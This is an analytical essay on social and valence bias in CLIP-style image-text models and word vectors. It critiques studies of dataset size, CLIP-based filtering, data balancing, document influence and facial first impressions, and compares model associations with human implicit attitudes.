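The regression pools tests about flowers with tests about people, so a higher coefficient for a dataset could mean that models trained on it have stronger social bias or that they learn valence better. The correlations between d and performance help separate these explanations. Models that did better on the 35 image tasks also tended to have a higher d for flowers (r = 0.56 overall) and for instruments (r = 0.78). Across the four modality combinations, the correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.69 for flowers and from 0.71 to 0.82 for instruments.

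The social tests showed no such pattern. For race, the only clear correlation was 0.35, in the all-image tests. For gender, two correlations were negative (−0.51 and −0.27). Most of the others were not significant. If better data strengthened every association, these correlations should also have been positive. A dataset that produces better models can therefore raise the average d by strengthening only the flower and instrument associations.

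The estimated effect of dataset size fits this explanation. The regression lets the effect vary between the 20 groups, and the published variances imply a correlation of about 0.8 between a group's average d and the effect of dataset size in that group. More data goes with a higher d mainly in the flower and instrument groups, where d is already high. In about three groups out of ten, more data would go with a lower d. These estimates are rough because there are only 20 groups, but they suggest that 0.062 is a poor guide to the effect of dataset size on social bias.

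Better knowledge of valence probably can't explain DFN's whole coefficient, though, and some of it probably comes from the tests on people. Flowers and instruments account for eight of the 26 tests. If only these tests changed, their average would have to rise 3.25 times as much as the overall average. For the seven families in the middle of the table, that is a rise of 1.0 to 1.3 above CC12M, which is possible if the CC12M models do poorly on these tests. For DFN, it is almost 2.0. Since d can't exceed 2, the CC12M models would need to show almost no preference for flowers or instruments.

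The regression uses the sign of d as well as its size. For photos of young and old people, the average d is negative. If a dataset changed it from −0.6 to −0.1, this would count as an increase of 0.5, even though the association would have become weaker. "More bias" therefore means further in the direction expected from people, not further from zero.

Fitting the regression to the 2,358 social results alone, with separate dataset effects for race, gender and age, would solve most of these problems. The team released its data, so this would take little work.

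### Why the standard errors may be too small

Each model contributes 26 results, and the regression has no random effect for the individual model. It therefore assumes that a model's results are independent after accounting for the type of test and the model's listed properties. They probably aren't independent, because if a training run happened to produce a model with unusually strong associations, several of its results would be high together.

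Even a small correlation between results from the same model would matter, because each model has only one dataset. If the residual errors of any two such results had a correlation of 0.1, the standard errors of the dataset coefficients should be about √(1 + 25 × 0.1), or 1.9, times as large. DFN would still differ from CC12M, with a p-value of about 0.005. But the p-value for LAION would rise from 0.002 to about 0.09, and the p-value for dataset size from 0.037 to about 0.27.

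The value of 0.1 is only an illustration. Adding a random effect for each model would estimate the dependence from the data. A second random effect, for each of the 26 datasets, would account for models trained on the same pairs. With both effects included, the evidence for DFN would probably remain the strongest, but the already weak evidence for differences among the other families might disappear.

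### Does more data increase bias or reduce it?

Studies disagree about the effect of dataset size, largely because they measure different things. According to Ghate and colleagues, Berg and colleagues compared nine CLIP models in 2022 and found less gender bias in those trained on larger datasets. Ghate and colleagues tested a much wider range of models and associations and found that d, if anything, increased slightly with dataset size.

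Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, looked at one harmful label in 14 models. Some were trained on LAION-400M and the others on LAION-2B, which has about five times as many pairs. The test photos show 597 people with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts, which removes many differences in expression and clothing that affect other tests. For each photo, a model divided its probability among eight labels: "human being", "animal", three kinds of ape, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

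With the larger dataset, the probability of "criminal" in the larger models (ViT-L) was 65% higher for Black men and 69% higher for Latino men. In the smaller models (ViT-B), it was 20% lower for Black men and 47% lower for Latino men. Across all the models, more data made the ape labels less likely.

The result for the larger models comes from only three sets of weights. Two of these appear to be snapshots from consecutive passes through LAION-400M in a single training run, so the comparison is essentially between two models. Judging by the file names, the LAION-2B model processed about 32 billion pairs during training, compared with about 13 billion for the LAION-400M model. The longer training could have contributed to the difference, and so could the fixed list of labels. The eight probabilities must add up to one, so a model that assigns less to "gorilla" must assign more to the other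 labels, only one of which is neutral.

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, also compared models trained on the two LAION datasets. The average probability of "criminal" for Black men rose from 0.22 with the smaller dataset to 0.65 with the larger one, LAION-2B. But according to a Mozilla Foundation summary, the rate of hateful and stereotyped content was also nearly 12% higher in LAION-2B. Since size and content changed together, the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

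In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) tried to separate the effects of model size, dataset size and data source. They compared OpenAI's models with LAION models in two sizes, using two sets of photos, FairFace and PATA. They measured skew as the relative gap in how often a model gives two groups the same label. If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminal, the skew is 0.5. For race, they averaged the skew over all pairs of groups. The table gives their figures for crime labels.

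| Model size | Training data | Gender, FairFace | Gender, PATA | Race, FairFace | Race, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 3.59 |
| Smaller | LAION-400M | 0.45 | 1.86 | 1.64 | 0.69 |
| Smaller | LAION-2B | 1.07 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
| Larger | OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 0.23 | 0.20 | 5.28 | 1.54 |
| Larger | LAION-400M | 2.18 | 3.10 | 2.76 | 2.18 |
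| Larger | LAION-2B | 2.65 | 1.24 | 4.02 | 4.64 |

When LAION grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs, skew rose in six of the eight comparisons in Al Sahili and colleagues' table, and in 14 of 24 when the measures based on adjectives are included. They write that every measure of bias got worse, but these results are more mixed.

The paper's conclusion about the data source is also hard to accept as stated. According to the abstract, replacing OpenAI's data with LAION makes the models fairer on gender and less fair on race. For crime labels, the figures mostly show the opposite. The LAION-400M models have higher gender skew in three of four comparisons and lower racial skew in three of four. The source seems to matter, but its effect depends on the photos and the size of the model. These models gave crime labels to only 3% to 13% of the photos, and a relative gap is unstable when a label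 is rare because the denominator is small.

The largest of these comparisons, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), tested 194 models for a different problem, spurious correlations, which are shortcuts such as using a person's gender to guess their hair colour. Each model was scored by its accuracy on the group it handled worst, often blond men. In a second test, the models had to identify the type of car in pictures where the background and a nearby object could both mislead them. The table gives rank correlations with ordinary accuracy and with accuracy on the worst group, so higher values are better.

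| Property of the model | Ordinary image classification | Hair colour, worst group | Car type, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Models trained on more data therefore tended to make fewer errors of this kind, while larger models had no clear advantage on the harder test. Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. Scaling up lowered accuracy on the worst group of cars by 4.2 percentage points on average, but accuracy rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, so the average is of little use for predicting how size will affect any one model.

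In the same study, models trained on DFNDR-2B, a carefully selected dataset of about 2 billion pairs, averaged 78.7% on the worst group of cars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on a web crawl of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to data selection. But these averages come from different architectures, and models trained on MetaCLIP2-2.5B, another selected dataset of similar size, averaged only 49.7%.

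A model can do well on such a test and still have strong valence associations. Models trained on DFN-5B had the best average for hair colour (86.2% on the worst group), although the DFN family has the highest coefficient in the regression by Ghate and colleagues. To recognise a blond man, a model has to keep hair colour separate from gender, but it can still place his photo nearer to unpleasant words than a woman's photo.

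*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* compared 43 CLIP models with human first impressions of faces. The structure of a model's impressions resembled that of people's more closely when the model was trained on a larger dataset. Human-like impressions of traits that a photo can't show, such as trustworthiness, appeared only in models trained on the largest dataset. Models also reproduced an impression more strongly when people agreed more about it. More data can thus reduce crude errors, such as labelling people as apes, while making subtler human-like associations more likely.

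### When older models choose the data

Many recent training sets partly reflect an older model's associations. LAION's developers took image-text pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used OpenAI's CLIP to drop pairs whose image and text embeddings had a low cosine similarity. For LAION-400M, Birhane and colleagues give cut-offs of 0.30 and 0.28 for two versions of CLIP. A model trained on LAION therefore depends indirectly on OpenAI's unpublished data.

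A filter based on CLIP scores could pass CLIP's associations on to the data it keeps. Suppose the web has the same number of pleasant captions for photos of each of two groups. CLIP gives these photo-caption pairs an average cosine similarity of 0.30 for the first group and 0.29 for the second, and the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03. A filter with a cut-off of 0.30 then keeps 50% of the first group's pleasant captions and 37% of the second's.

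If the filter treats unpleasant captions of the two groups equally, the filtered data have a log odds ratio of ln(0.50/0.37), or about 0.3, in favour of the first group. In the ideal case where cosine similarity follows pointwise mutual information, a new model with a temperature of 0.01 would learn a cosine gap of 0.003 from captions that were balanced before filtering. A stricter cut-off of 0.33 would keep 16% of the first group's pleasant captions and 9% of the second's, and the gap would be about 0.0055. Both gaps are smaller than CLIP's original gap of 0.01, so in this example the inherited association would fade over several generations of models. Filtering would also add to any imbalance already on the web.

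Ghate and colleagues argue that filtering by neural networks increases bias, and their main evidence is DFN's high coefficient. It is 0.21 higher than CommonPool's, which is the fairest comparison because DFN's developers selected their pairs from that pool. However, DataComp comes from the same pool and also relies on CLIP scores, yet its coefficient is slightly lower than CommonPool's, so filtering by a model doesn't always raise d. DFN's developers wanted pairs that would produce accurate models, and accurate models tend to have a higher d for flowers and instruments, which could account for part of the difference.

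A cleaner test would filter a single pool of pairs in several ways, including at random. Researchers could then train the same architecture on the same number of pairs from each version and compare the models' associations. Differences in their social test results would be due to the filter, apart from variation between training runs.

### Balancing the data and retraining

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues came much closer to showing cause, because they changed the data and trained the models themselves. They trained over 150 CLIP models, each on one billion image-text pairs from WebLI, Google's collection of web images. The models came in two sizes, with embeddings of 384 or 768 numbers, and they trained each setup three times from different random starting points.

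To balance the data, an algorithm gave each pair a weight q between 0 and 1, and the team used these weights to decide which pairs to keep. Let s be 1 if a pair shows or mentions a woman, π the target share of women, and y 1 if the pair involves a particular occupation. The algorithm looks for weights that bring two averages close to zero:

average of q × (s − π) ≈ 0

average of q × (s − π) × y ≈ 0

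The first condition gives women their target share of the data. Together, the two conditions make the occupation equally common among pairs with and without women. Suppose a dataset has 500 pairs showing women, 40 of them nurses, and 500 showing men, 10 of them nurses. Nurses make up 8% of the women and 2% of the men. If the algorithm drops 30 female nurses and 30 men in other jobs, it keeps 470 pairs for each gender, with 10 nurses in each. On the real data, the algorithm had to satisfy many such conditions at once and kept about 90% of the pairs.

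The team detected gender and occupation separately in the images and the captions because the two can differ. In one pair, the caption described a male doctor asleep on a couch, but the image classifier detected a woman. The algorithm therefore removed the correlation for every combination of image and caption labels.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a general preference for one gender, such as giving "man" a higher probability than "woman" for photos with no evidence of either. Association bias is a tendency to link an occupation more strongly to one gender than to the other. An embedding association test (EAT) measures something closer to association bias, because a general preference for one gender cancels out.

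Balancing the data reduced both kinds of bias. In models trained on the original data, longer training increased association bias, as one would expect if the models were gradually learning it from the data.

The team also tried to remove indirect links between gender and occupations. A language model suggested 42 proxies, such as "briefcase", "helmet" and "sewing", that might connect the two. Removing the proxies' correlation with gender helped reduce representation bias, but association bias was worse than when only gender and occupation were balanced. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think the extra conditions competed with the original ones, because the algorithm couldn't satisfy them all. They also point out that balancing an incomplete set of proxies can, in theory, strengthen the remaining indirect links. So the result isn't evidence that indirect links are unimportant.

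### Early or late balancing

Some models started on the original data and then switched to balanced data, and others did the reverse. The data used last largely determined representation bias, a general preference for one gender, even when that final stage made up only 10% of training. Fine-tuning a finished model on balanced data is therefore an effective way to correct this bias.

Association bias changed more slowly. It depended on how much of the training used balanced data, regardless of whether those data came first or last. A short period of fine-tuning at the end would leave most of the bias in place, so the team recommends using balanced data from the start. This suggests that brief fine-tuning may also do little to change d in valence tests, although valence may not behave exactly like occupation.

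### How large was the effect?

The team reports its large set of experiments in charts and significance tests. It gives exact figures for association bias in a separate comparison of two SigLIP models, each trained on 10 billion examples from a higher-quality part of WebLI. One was trained on the original data and the other on data balanced with proxies. For each occupation, the program sampled one photo of a man and one of a woman, and the model chose which person had that job. The table shows the percentage-point difference between how often the model chose each gender, for the occupation where that difference was largest.

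| Test photos | Original data | Balanced data | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 | 23% |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 | 12% |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 | 28% |

On FairFace, the model trained on the original data chose the favoured gender about 69% of the time for its most lopsided occupation. With balanced data, the figure was about 65%. Balancing therefore reduced the association modestly, but most of it remained. These figures may understate what balancing can do, since the team used the version with proxies, which had worked less well for association bias. But they describe only the worst occupation for one pair of models, and that result can vary by chance between training runs.

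The remaining bias could come from people and jobs that the labels miss, or from uniforms, tools and workplaces that the 42 proxies don't cover. Captions may also describe women and men differently in ways unrelated to job titles.

Balancing also removed many pictures of people. The number of objects labelled "adult" fell by about 25%, while most other features of the data hardly changed. A model trained on fewer pictures of people might learn weaker associations about them even without balancing. However, the models could still distinguish men from women about as well as before, which counts against a general loss of knowledge about people. A better control would measure association bias after removing the same number of pictures of people at random. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues removed such pictures at random, but to study accuracy. The models became better at classifying objects and worse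 at matching pictures with captions, just as they had after balancing.

In the SigLIP comparison, the model trained on balanced data did slightly better on every measure of quality. For example, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, rose from 77.0% to 77.5%.

The same algorithm could test valence if researchers replaced occupation with a label for pleasant or unpleasant captions and balanced that label across gender, race or age. If captions cause the social associations, d for those groups should move towards zero, while d for flowers should stay about the same. If d for race barely changed, the association would more likely come from indirect links or from features of the test photos.

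### Tracing associations to single documents

For word vectors, researchers have identified which training texts affect the associations most. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) estimated how an EAT score would change if a single document were removed from the training text. They studied GloVe vectors trained on 20 years of New York Times articles and on a simplified version of Wikipedia. One test compared how strongly science and arts words are associated with men and women. The other, a valence test, compared how strongly musical instruments and weapons are associated with pleasant and unpleasant words.

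Retraining once for every article would take far too long. But GloVe learns from a table of how often words occur near each other, and that table is the sum of the tables for individual documents. Removing a document means subtracting its counts. Brunet and colleagues then approximated each affected word's new vector without retraining:

new vector ≈ old vector − H⁻¹ × (gradient with new counts − gradient with old counts)

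The gradient gives the direction in which the training error rises fastest, and H measures how quickly the gradient changes near the old vector. The calculation treats the vectors of neighbouring words as fixed, so the program can update each word's vector separately. The program then recalculates d from the new vectors.

The effect of one article is usually too small to check, because scores vary slightly between training runs on identical text. The team therefore removed sets of 10 to 10,000 documents and retrained the vectors several times. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones in all four combinations of text and test (r² of at least 0.985). Of the 40 sets chosen for their predicted effect, 38 changed d significantly when removed, compared with two of 36 randomly chosen sets, about as many as chance would produce. This suggests that the changes depended on the content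 of the documents removed, not just on the loss of some text.

Removing 1,000 New York Times articles, 0.07% of the total, from the training data reversed the association of science with men in GloVe word vectors. Removing 10,000 articles chosen using GloVe also reduced the association in word2vec, another type of word vector, from 1.35 to 0.11. Most of the 50 most influential articles had effects that made intuitive sense. For example, an article about a glass ceiling for women in astronomy reduced the association, and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men, increased it.

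When the team used direct counts alone to pick the ten Wikipedia articles that contributed most to the association, removing those articles lowered d by 4%. Removing the ten articles chosen by the new method lowered it by 40%. Some of the most influential newspaper articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only related words. These results are experimental evidence that indirect co-occurrence can shape an association.

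These experiments show more clearly than any comparison between finished models that training data can cause an EAT score, including one for valence. But they don't show that changing the data would affect a CLIP-style model as strongly. GloVe learns directly from a table of counts, whereas a CLIP-style model consists of two large neural networks trained on images and captions. Brunet and colleagues also selected the documents specifically to change one score, and an ordinary filter would rarely remove such a concentrated set.

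Part of the strong response came from the test's choice of words. Many of the influential articles were about astronomy or contained "hers", and both words were among the rarest in their lists. The vectors of rare words move more when the text changes, and a few such words can shift the average for a whole set. The old-fashioned names in the age tests might make those scores similarly sensitive to small changes in a CLIP-style model's training data.

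## Do the training data reflect people's attitudes?

Training data only partly reflect people's attitudes. CLIP-style models match people's first impressions of faces best for traits people agree on. Vectors trained on text predict average results on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) better than they predict people's stated attitudes. But online images under-represent women more than text, public opinion or census data do, so a model could match its training images and still differ from people.

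Several kinds of selection separate people's attitudes from the training data, including which photos people take and post and which image-text pairs the developer filters out. People also tend to leave out of captions what they take for granted. For example, Seshadri and colleagues found that captions tend not to mention a mechanic's gender when he is male.

### First impressions of faces

People quickly judge strangers by their faces, even on traits a face can't show. For *Deep models of superficial face judgments* (2022), Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues generated about 1,000 realistic faces by computer and collected more than a million judgements of them. At least 30 people rated each face on each of 34 attributes, which included visible ones, such as hair colour, and ones a photo can't show, such as trustworthiness or belief in God.

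In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues ran the same faces through 43 CLIP models. Nine came from OpenAI, 29 came from Cherti and colleagues, and five were OpenAI models trained further on pictures of faces. A face's trustworthiness score was its cosine similarity with "a photo of someone who is trustworthy" minus its cosine similarity with "a photo of someone who is devious". The team calculated the rank correlation between each model's scores and people's average ratings. A value of 1 means the model and the raters put the faces in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

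The models matched people more closely on attributes where the raters agreed more with each other. Across the 34 attributes, the correlation between how much the raters agreed and how closely the models matched them was 0.73 for OpenAI's models, 0.76 for the face models and 0.72 for those from Cherti and colleagues.

Part of this pattern would arise even if models learned every impression equally well. When raters disagree, their average is noisy, and no model can predict the noise. If the average ratings have a reliability of 0.5, a model that matched the true averages exactly would correlate with the measured ones at only √0.5, or about 0.71. But this limit can't explain the weakest results. Peterson and colleagues fitted a simple linear model to the ratings and predicted most attributes with an R² above 0.5, which is a correlation above 0.7. They don't name trustworthiness as an exception,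 yet CLIP models trained on the largest dataset reached an average correlation of only 0.36 for it.

The visibility of an attribute is harder to rule out as an explanation. Raters agree about whether a face looks happy because they can see the smile, and smiles probably appear in captions more often than honesty does. Agreement among raters could therefore predict the models' performance even if social consensus had no influence of its own. Comparing attributes that are equally visible but differ in how much people agree about them would separate the effect of consensus from that of visibility.

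Wolfe and colleagues also report a t-value of 25.5 for rater agreement in a regression on 918 results. This overstates the evidence, because the results come from only 34 attributes, each with a single value for rater agreement. With 34 observations, a correlation of 0.72 gives a t-value of about 5.9, which is still very unlikely to occur by chance.

### Larger datasets and subtler impressions

Cherti and colleagues trained the same three architectures for the same three lengths of time on each of three LAION datasets, which makes the effect of dataset size easier to interpret than in most comparisons of finished models. The table gives the average correlation with human ratings for the nine models in each column.

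| Attribute | 80 million pairs | 400 million pairs | 2 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Cute | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Electable | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gay | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Smug | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| White | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

According to the abstract, human-like impressions of unobservable attributes, "like trustworthiness and sexuality", emerge only with the largest dataset. This is true of trustworthiness, but the correlation for sexuality was already 0.30 with the smallest dataset and rose gradually. "Smart" and "electable", also unobservable, improved between 80 million and 400 million pairs and then stopped improving.

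The result for "White" is odd, since skin colour is visible and the raters agreed about it fairly well. One possible reason is that people seldom mention in a caption that someone is White, so the phrase "someone who is white" may not be closely tied to White faces. Another is that "white" in a caption can also describe a shirt or a wall. If either explanation is right, the mismatch between the model and people comes from the captions rather than from disagreement among the raters.

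### Why graded scores are more informative

The average correlation is above zero for 28 of the 34 attributes with the smallest dataset, 30 with the middle one and 31 with the largest. These counts hardly change, but they leave out nearly all the variation in how strong the correlations are. "Trustworthy" at 0.04 counts as much as "happy" at 0.86, and 13 of the 31 positive correlations with the largest dataset are below 0.4.

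Graded scores are also harder to match by chance, since two unrelated orderings of 1,000 faces would rarely correlate beyond ±0.06. People and models here scored the same faces, unlike in the study of 131 models.

Still, a model's scores can correlate highly with people's ratings even if the two depend on different cues. In the CLIP model that Wolfe and colleagues examined in detail, faces that scored as trustworthy also tended to score as happy and smart, whereas people tended to rate trustworthy faces as cute. The faces include simulated children, so age may explain some of the human pattern. Recalculating the correlation for trustworthiness among adults with similar expressions would show how much of it depends on smiles and youth.

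A correlation also doesn't measure the overall level of the scores. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) used 102 photographs and ratings from 2,513 people to study language models that accept images, and found that the models systematically overrate attractiveness. Such a model could rank faces exactly as people do and still score every face too high.

The ratings in both studies are explicit judgements, and those of the generated faces came mostly from White Americans. The ratings show that CLIP models partly reproduce first impressions that people are willing to state, but they don't show whether the models also resemble people on indirect tests.

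### Implicit and explicit attitudes

*Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data* (Bhatia and Walasek, 2023) compared word vectors with people's implicit and explicit attitudes. It used about 200,000 responses from Project Implicit on 95 pairs of topics, including dogs and cats, astrology and science, and gay and straight people. Each pair had an average IAT score and 11 explicit measures, such as which topic participants preferred and which they thought their culture favoured.

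They tried two ways of predicting these attitudes from vectors trained on news articles. The first was the embedding association test (EAT) for words, without the final division by the standard deviation, which they found obscured differences between topics. For the second, they trained a program to predict a word's pleasantness from its vector, using 13,915 words that people had rated. The program then predicted ratings for "astrology" and "science", and they took the difference.

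| Method | What it predicts | R² |
|---|---|---|
| EAT with the original IAT words | IAT scores | 0.13 |
| EAT with the whole rated list, split in half | IAT scores | 0.20 |
| Predicted pleasantness | IAT scores | 0.26 |
| Predicted pleasantness | Beliefs about what the culture favours | 0.13 |

Predicted pleasantness predicted IAT scores better than it predicted any explicit measure. Of the 11 explicit measures, it best predicted beliefs about the culture, and it did not significantly predict eight of the others or their variants. Self-reported preference alone accounted for 24% of the variation in IAT scores, and adding predicted pleasantness raised this to 41%. The vectors therefore contain information about IAT results that people's own reports don't.

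The difference between the IAT and cultural beliefs is less certain. The R² of 0.26 for the IAT corresponds to a correlation of 0.51, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.65. That interval includes 0.36, the correlation for cultural beliefs (R² = 0.13), so the vectors may track what people think their culture favours nearly as well as they track the IAT. Bhatia and Walasek also found that predictions were better for topics on which participants felt cultural pressure to think a certain way.

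Charlesworth and Cunningham (2024), in *Echoes of Culture*, reached a similar conclusion with 55 topics and about 100,000 American participants. Vectors from contemporary English were strongly related to implicitly measured attitudes but not to explicit ones. The relationship with implicit attitudes also held in English books from the past 200 years and in most of 53 other languages.

That breadth makes the result more robust, but it weakens the interpretation that the vectors reflect attitudes recorded by present-day Americans, because writers who died in the nineteenth century and people writing in other languages can't have been recording those attitudes. Either these attitudes are very old and widespread, or the vectors reflect things that many societies evaluate alike. Topics such as love and money, or rich and poor, could produce a strong correlation even without much agreement on race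 or age.

At least for group averages, the associations in word vectors resemble indirect measures of people's attitudes more than direct ones, so calling them "implicit" is more than an analogy. The word still can't mean for models what it may mean for people, because models have no private attitude to conceal. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* could not establish that the resemblance to indirect measures is closer, because it compared its vectors only with IATs.

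However, the match is modest. On the four valence tests from that earlier paper, Bhatia and Walasek confirm that the EAT gets the direction of all four effects right, but its correlation with the size of the human effects is only 0.26. Four tests are too few for a reliable correlation, but across all 95 topics the correlation is still only about 0.36.

The evidence is also weaker for pictures. Predicted pleasantness had an R² of 0.55 for IATs that used words but 0.12 for those that used images, where the researchers had to substitute phrases such as "old people" for the photos. With that phrase, predicted pleasantness was higher for the old than for the young, the opposite of the human result. The 131 CLIP-style models showed the same reversal with photos of faces. Bhatia and Walasek attribute their result to a rare phrase, but the similar result with photos is a reason not to attribute the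 models' reversal entirely to six unusual photos per group. A CLIP-style model can take the original IAT pictures as input, so researchers could repeat the comparison with implicit and explicit attitudes without substituting words.

### Images are more lopsided than text

CLIP-style models learn from both images and text, which portray society differently. In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault and colleagues examined 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse" and "banker", in more than a million images and billions of words from Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb. Gender associations were stronger in the images than in the text, for categories associated with women as well as those associated with men. Women were also under-represented, substantially more so in images than in text, public opinion or US census data.

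Images may be more lopsided than text partly because a sentence can mention a banker without indicating gender, while a photo of a banker usually shows someone who looks like a man or a woman. The team suggests in an article by Counts for UC Berkeley that gender neutrality may be harder to achieve in images.

A model that reproduced the associations in these images exactly would link occupations with gender more strongly than the public does. A comparison that checks only the direction of the associations would miss this, because the images exaggerate associations that people already have. However, a dataset can show too few women and still associate them with pleasant words. In LAION-400M, captions for images of women are less often negative than captions for images of men.

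Online images also distort age. An analysis of 1.4 million of them found that women appear younger than men across occupations and social roles, according to Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online*. A model trained on such images could partly confuse being older with being male, and its results on age would then depend on its gender associations.

Guilbeault and colleagues also ran an experiment with a nationally representative sample. Participants who searched Google for images of occupations afterward held more gender-biased beliefs than those who searched for written descriptions. Online images therefore influence people's beliefs as well as reflect them, so a correlation between the two can't show which came first.

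Attitudes also change after a training set is finished. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V. Increase in bias from 2021-2024* reports that Americans' explicit bias on six topics, including race and age, fell sharply between 2007 and 2020. Bias then rose, according to the paper's title. The human effect size for race used with the 131 models dates from 1998, years before the models' training images were collected. These shifts probably have little effect on the direction of a strong association, but they make exact comparisons of size even less meaningful.

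### Do implicit biases belong to people or places?

If average IAT scores describe people's surroundings more than their individual beliefs, a training set and a group of participants could show the same associations because both reflect the same environment. *Modelling the IAT* proposed a version of this idea for language. It compared 16 IAT studies with word co-occurrence in a large body of text and concluded that the test reflects a "shallow linguistic environment" rather than deep personal attitudes.

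Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg made the broader case in *The Bias of Crowds* (2017). Their model treats implicit bias as the ease with which an association comes to mind, which depends on the situation as well as the person. They argue that this explains three puzzles:

- Individual scores change a lot over time, but group averages are stable.
- Children show as much bias as adults, although individual scores are unstable.
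- Individual scores predict behaviour weakly, but regional averages are strongly related to outcomes such as racial disparities in health and police use of force.

Students at 18 American campuses took an implicit test twice. Individual scores on the two tests correlated at 0.25, while campus averages correlated at 0.72. When the researchers randomly reassigned students to campuses in the data, the correlation between averages fell to about the individual level, so the higher correlation reflected real differences between campuses.

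Implicit bias can also differ between places for historical reasons. The National Academies' slides *Implicit bias reflects systemic racism* report a correlation between the share of the population that was enslaved in 1860 and implicit bias today, of 0.37 across counties and 0.64 across states. Present-day poverty, segregation and social mobility partly explain the link.

Connor and Evers object in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)* (2020) that implicit bias is better understood as a property of individuals that researchers measure with a lot of error. Averaging cancels the error, so group figures look stable even if places have no special role. A small calculation shows how strong this effect is. Suppose that 2% of the variance in scores lies between campuses, 23% consists of stable differences between students on the same campus, and the remaining 75% is noise. Individual scores then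 have a correlation of 0.25 over time. With 100 students per campus, the correlation between campus averages is

(0.02 + 0.23/100) / (0.02 + 0.98/100) ≈ 0.75

These invented figures are close to the real ones, although campuses account for only 2% of the variance. A stable average therefore doesn't mean that the environment explains most of the differences between people. Connor and Evers make the same point with days of the week. Average bias on each day of the week was stable (r = 0.95), but the day explained only about 0.01% of the variation between individuals.

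Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021), in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, reply that they claimed the variance between situations is more reliable and more closely related to real outcomes, not that it makes up most of the variance. They add that even stable individual differences can come from the environment, since a student who passes a Confederate monument every day may have a stable score because of the monument.

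The two sides agree on most of the statistics, but neither the campus data nor the simulations can settle what the stable part of a score is. Following people who move would be more informative. The environmental view would be supported if their scores drifted towards the average of their new home, and Connor and Evers would be supported if their scores stayed the same on average. Group averages are the right human measure for comparisons with models on either view. But the interpretation differs, because on the environmental view a model can match the average even if its training data don't reflect anyone's personal dislike.

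### Three explanations for agreement

People may put their attitudes into the data through what they photograph and how they describe it. If so, captions by people with different attitudes should produce models with different associations. Researchers could test this by asking two groups with opposite average IAT results to caption the same images, then training one model on each set of captions. The link between rater agreement and the models' impressions of faces is consistent with this explanation, but none of the studies above varied who wrote the captions.

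Alternatively, the same culture or facts may shape both people and data. *The cultural learning account of first impressions* argues that people's snap judgements of faces come from general associative learning, so people and models could pick up similar links from the same films and news pictures. The word-vector results persist across two centuries, which fits this explanation better than the first. Under this explanation, we would also expect some agreement in the captioning experiment even if the two groups' attitudes made no difference, because the images would be the same.

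Agreement between people and a model can also come from the test itself. If the older people in a set of photos smile less, this may affect both the human participants and the model, and the result will look like a shared attitude to age. Editing the photos so that everyone smiles equally would remove this source of agreement only if both the people and the model saw the edited versions, because human results from the original photos could still depend on the smiles.

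## Does agreement with human associations show harm?

Agreement with human associations doesn't by itself show harm. Some associations that match those of people have no effect on anyone, and some that are the opposite can still harm a group. The risk depends mostly on how a program uses the embeddings. Associations carry over strongly into image search, which ranks results by the model's similarity scores. When developers connect the model to a language model and train the combination, researchers have found no consistent link between the original model's associations and the combined system's output.

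### Representational and allocative harm

Allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. These definitions come from *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) defines the two harms similarly and adds capability fairness. This means that a system works equally well for every group unless a difference is justified, and gaps in performance are easier to measure than lost jobs or loans.

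*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) lists five forms of representational harm, following the researcher Kate Crawford. The examples in the table are invented, and the last column gives a judgement about tests like the 26 that Ghate and colleagues ran on 131 models.

| Form | Example in image search | Would a valence test detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | "Nurse" returns only women | Only if the stereotype is pleasant or unpleasant |
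| Under-representation | "Person laughing" returns few Black women | No |
| Denigration | An insult returns photos of one ethnic group | Probably |
| Poor recognition | The program fails to find people with darker skin | No |
| Ex-nomination (treating one group as the unnamed norm) | "Woman" returns mostly White women | No |

In the survey, 30 papers gave allocative harm as a reason for their work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to cite later harms they hadn't measured, such as unfair sorting of résumés.

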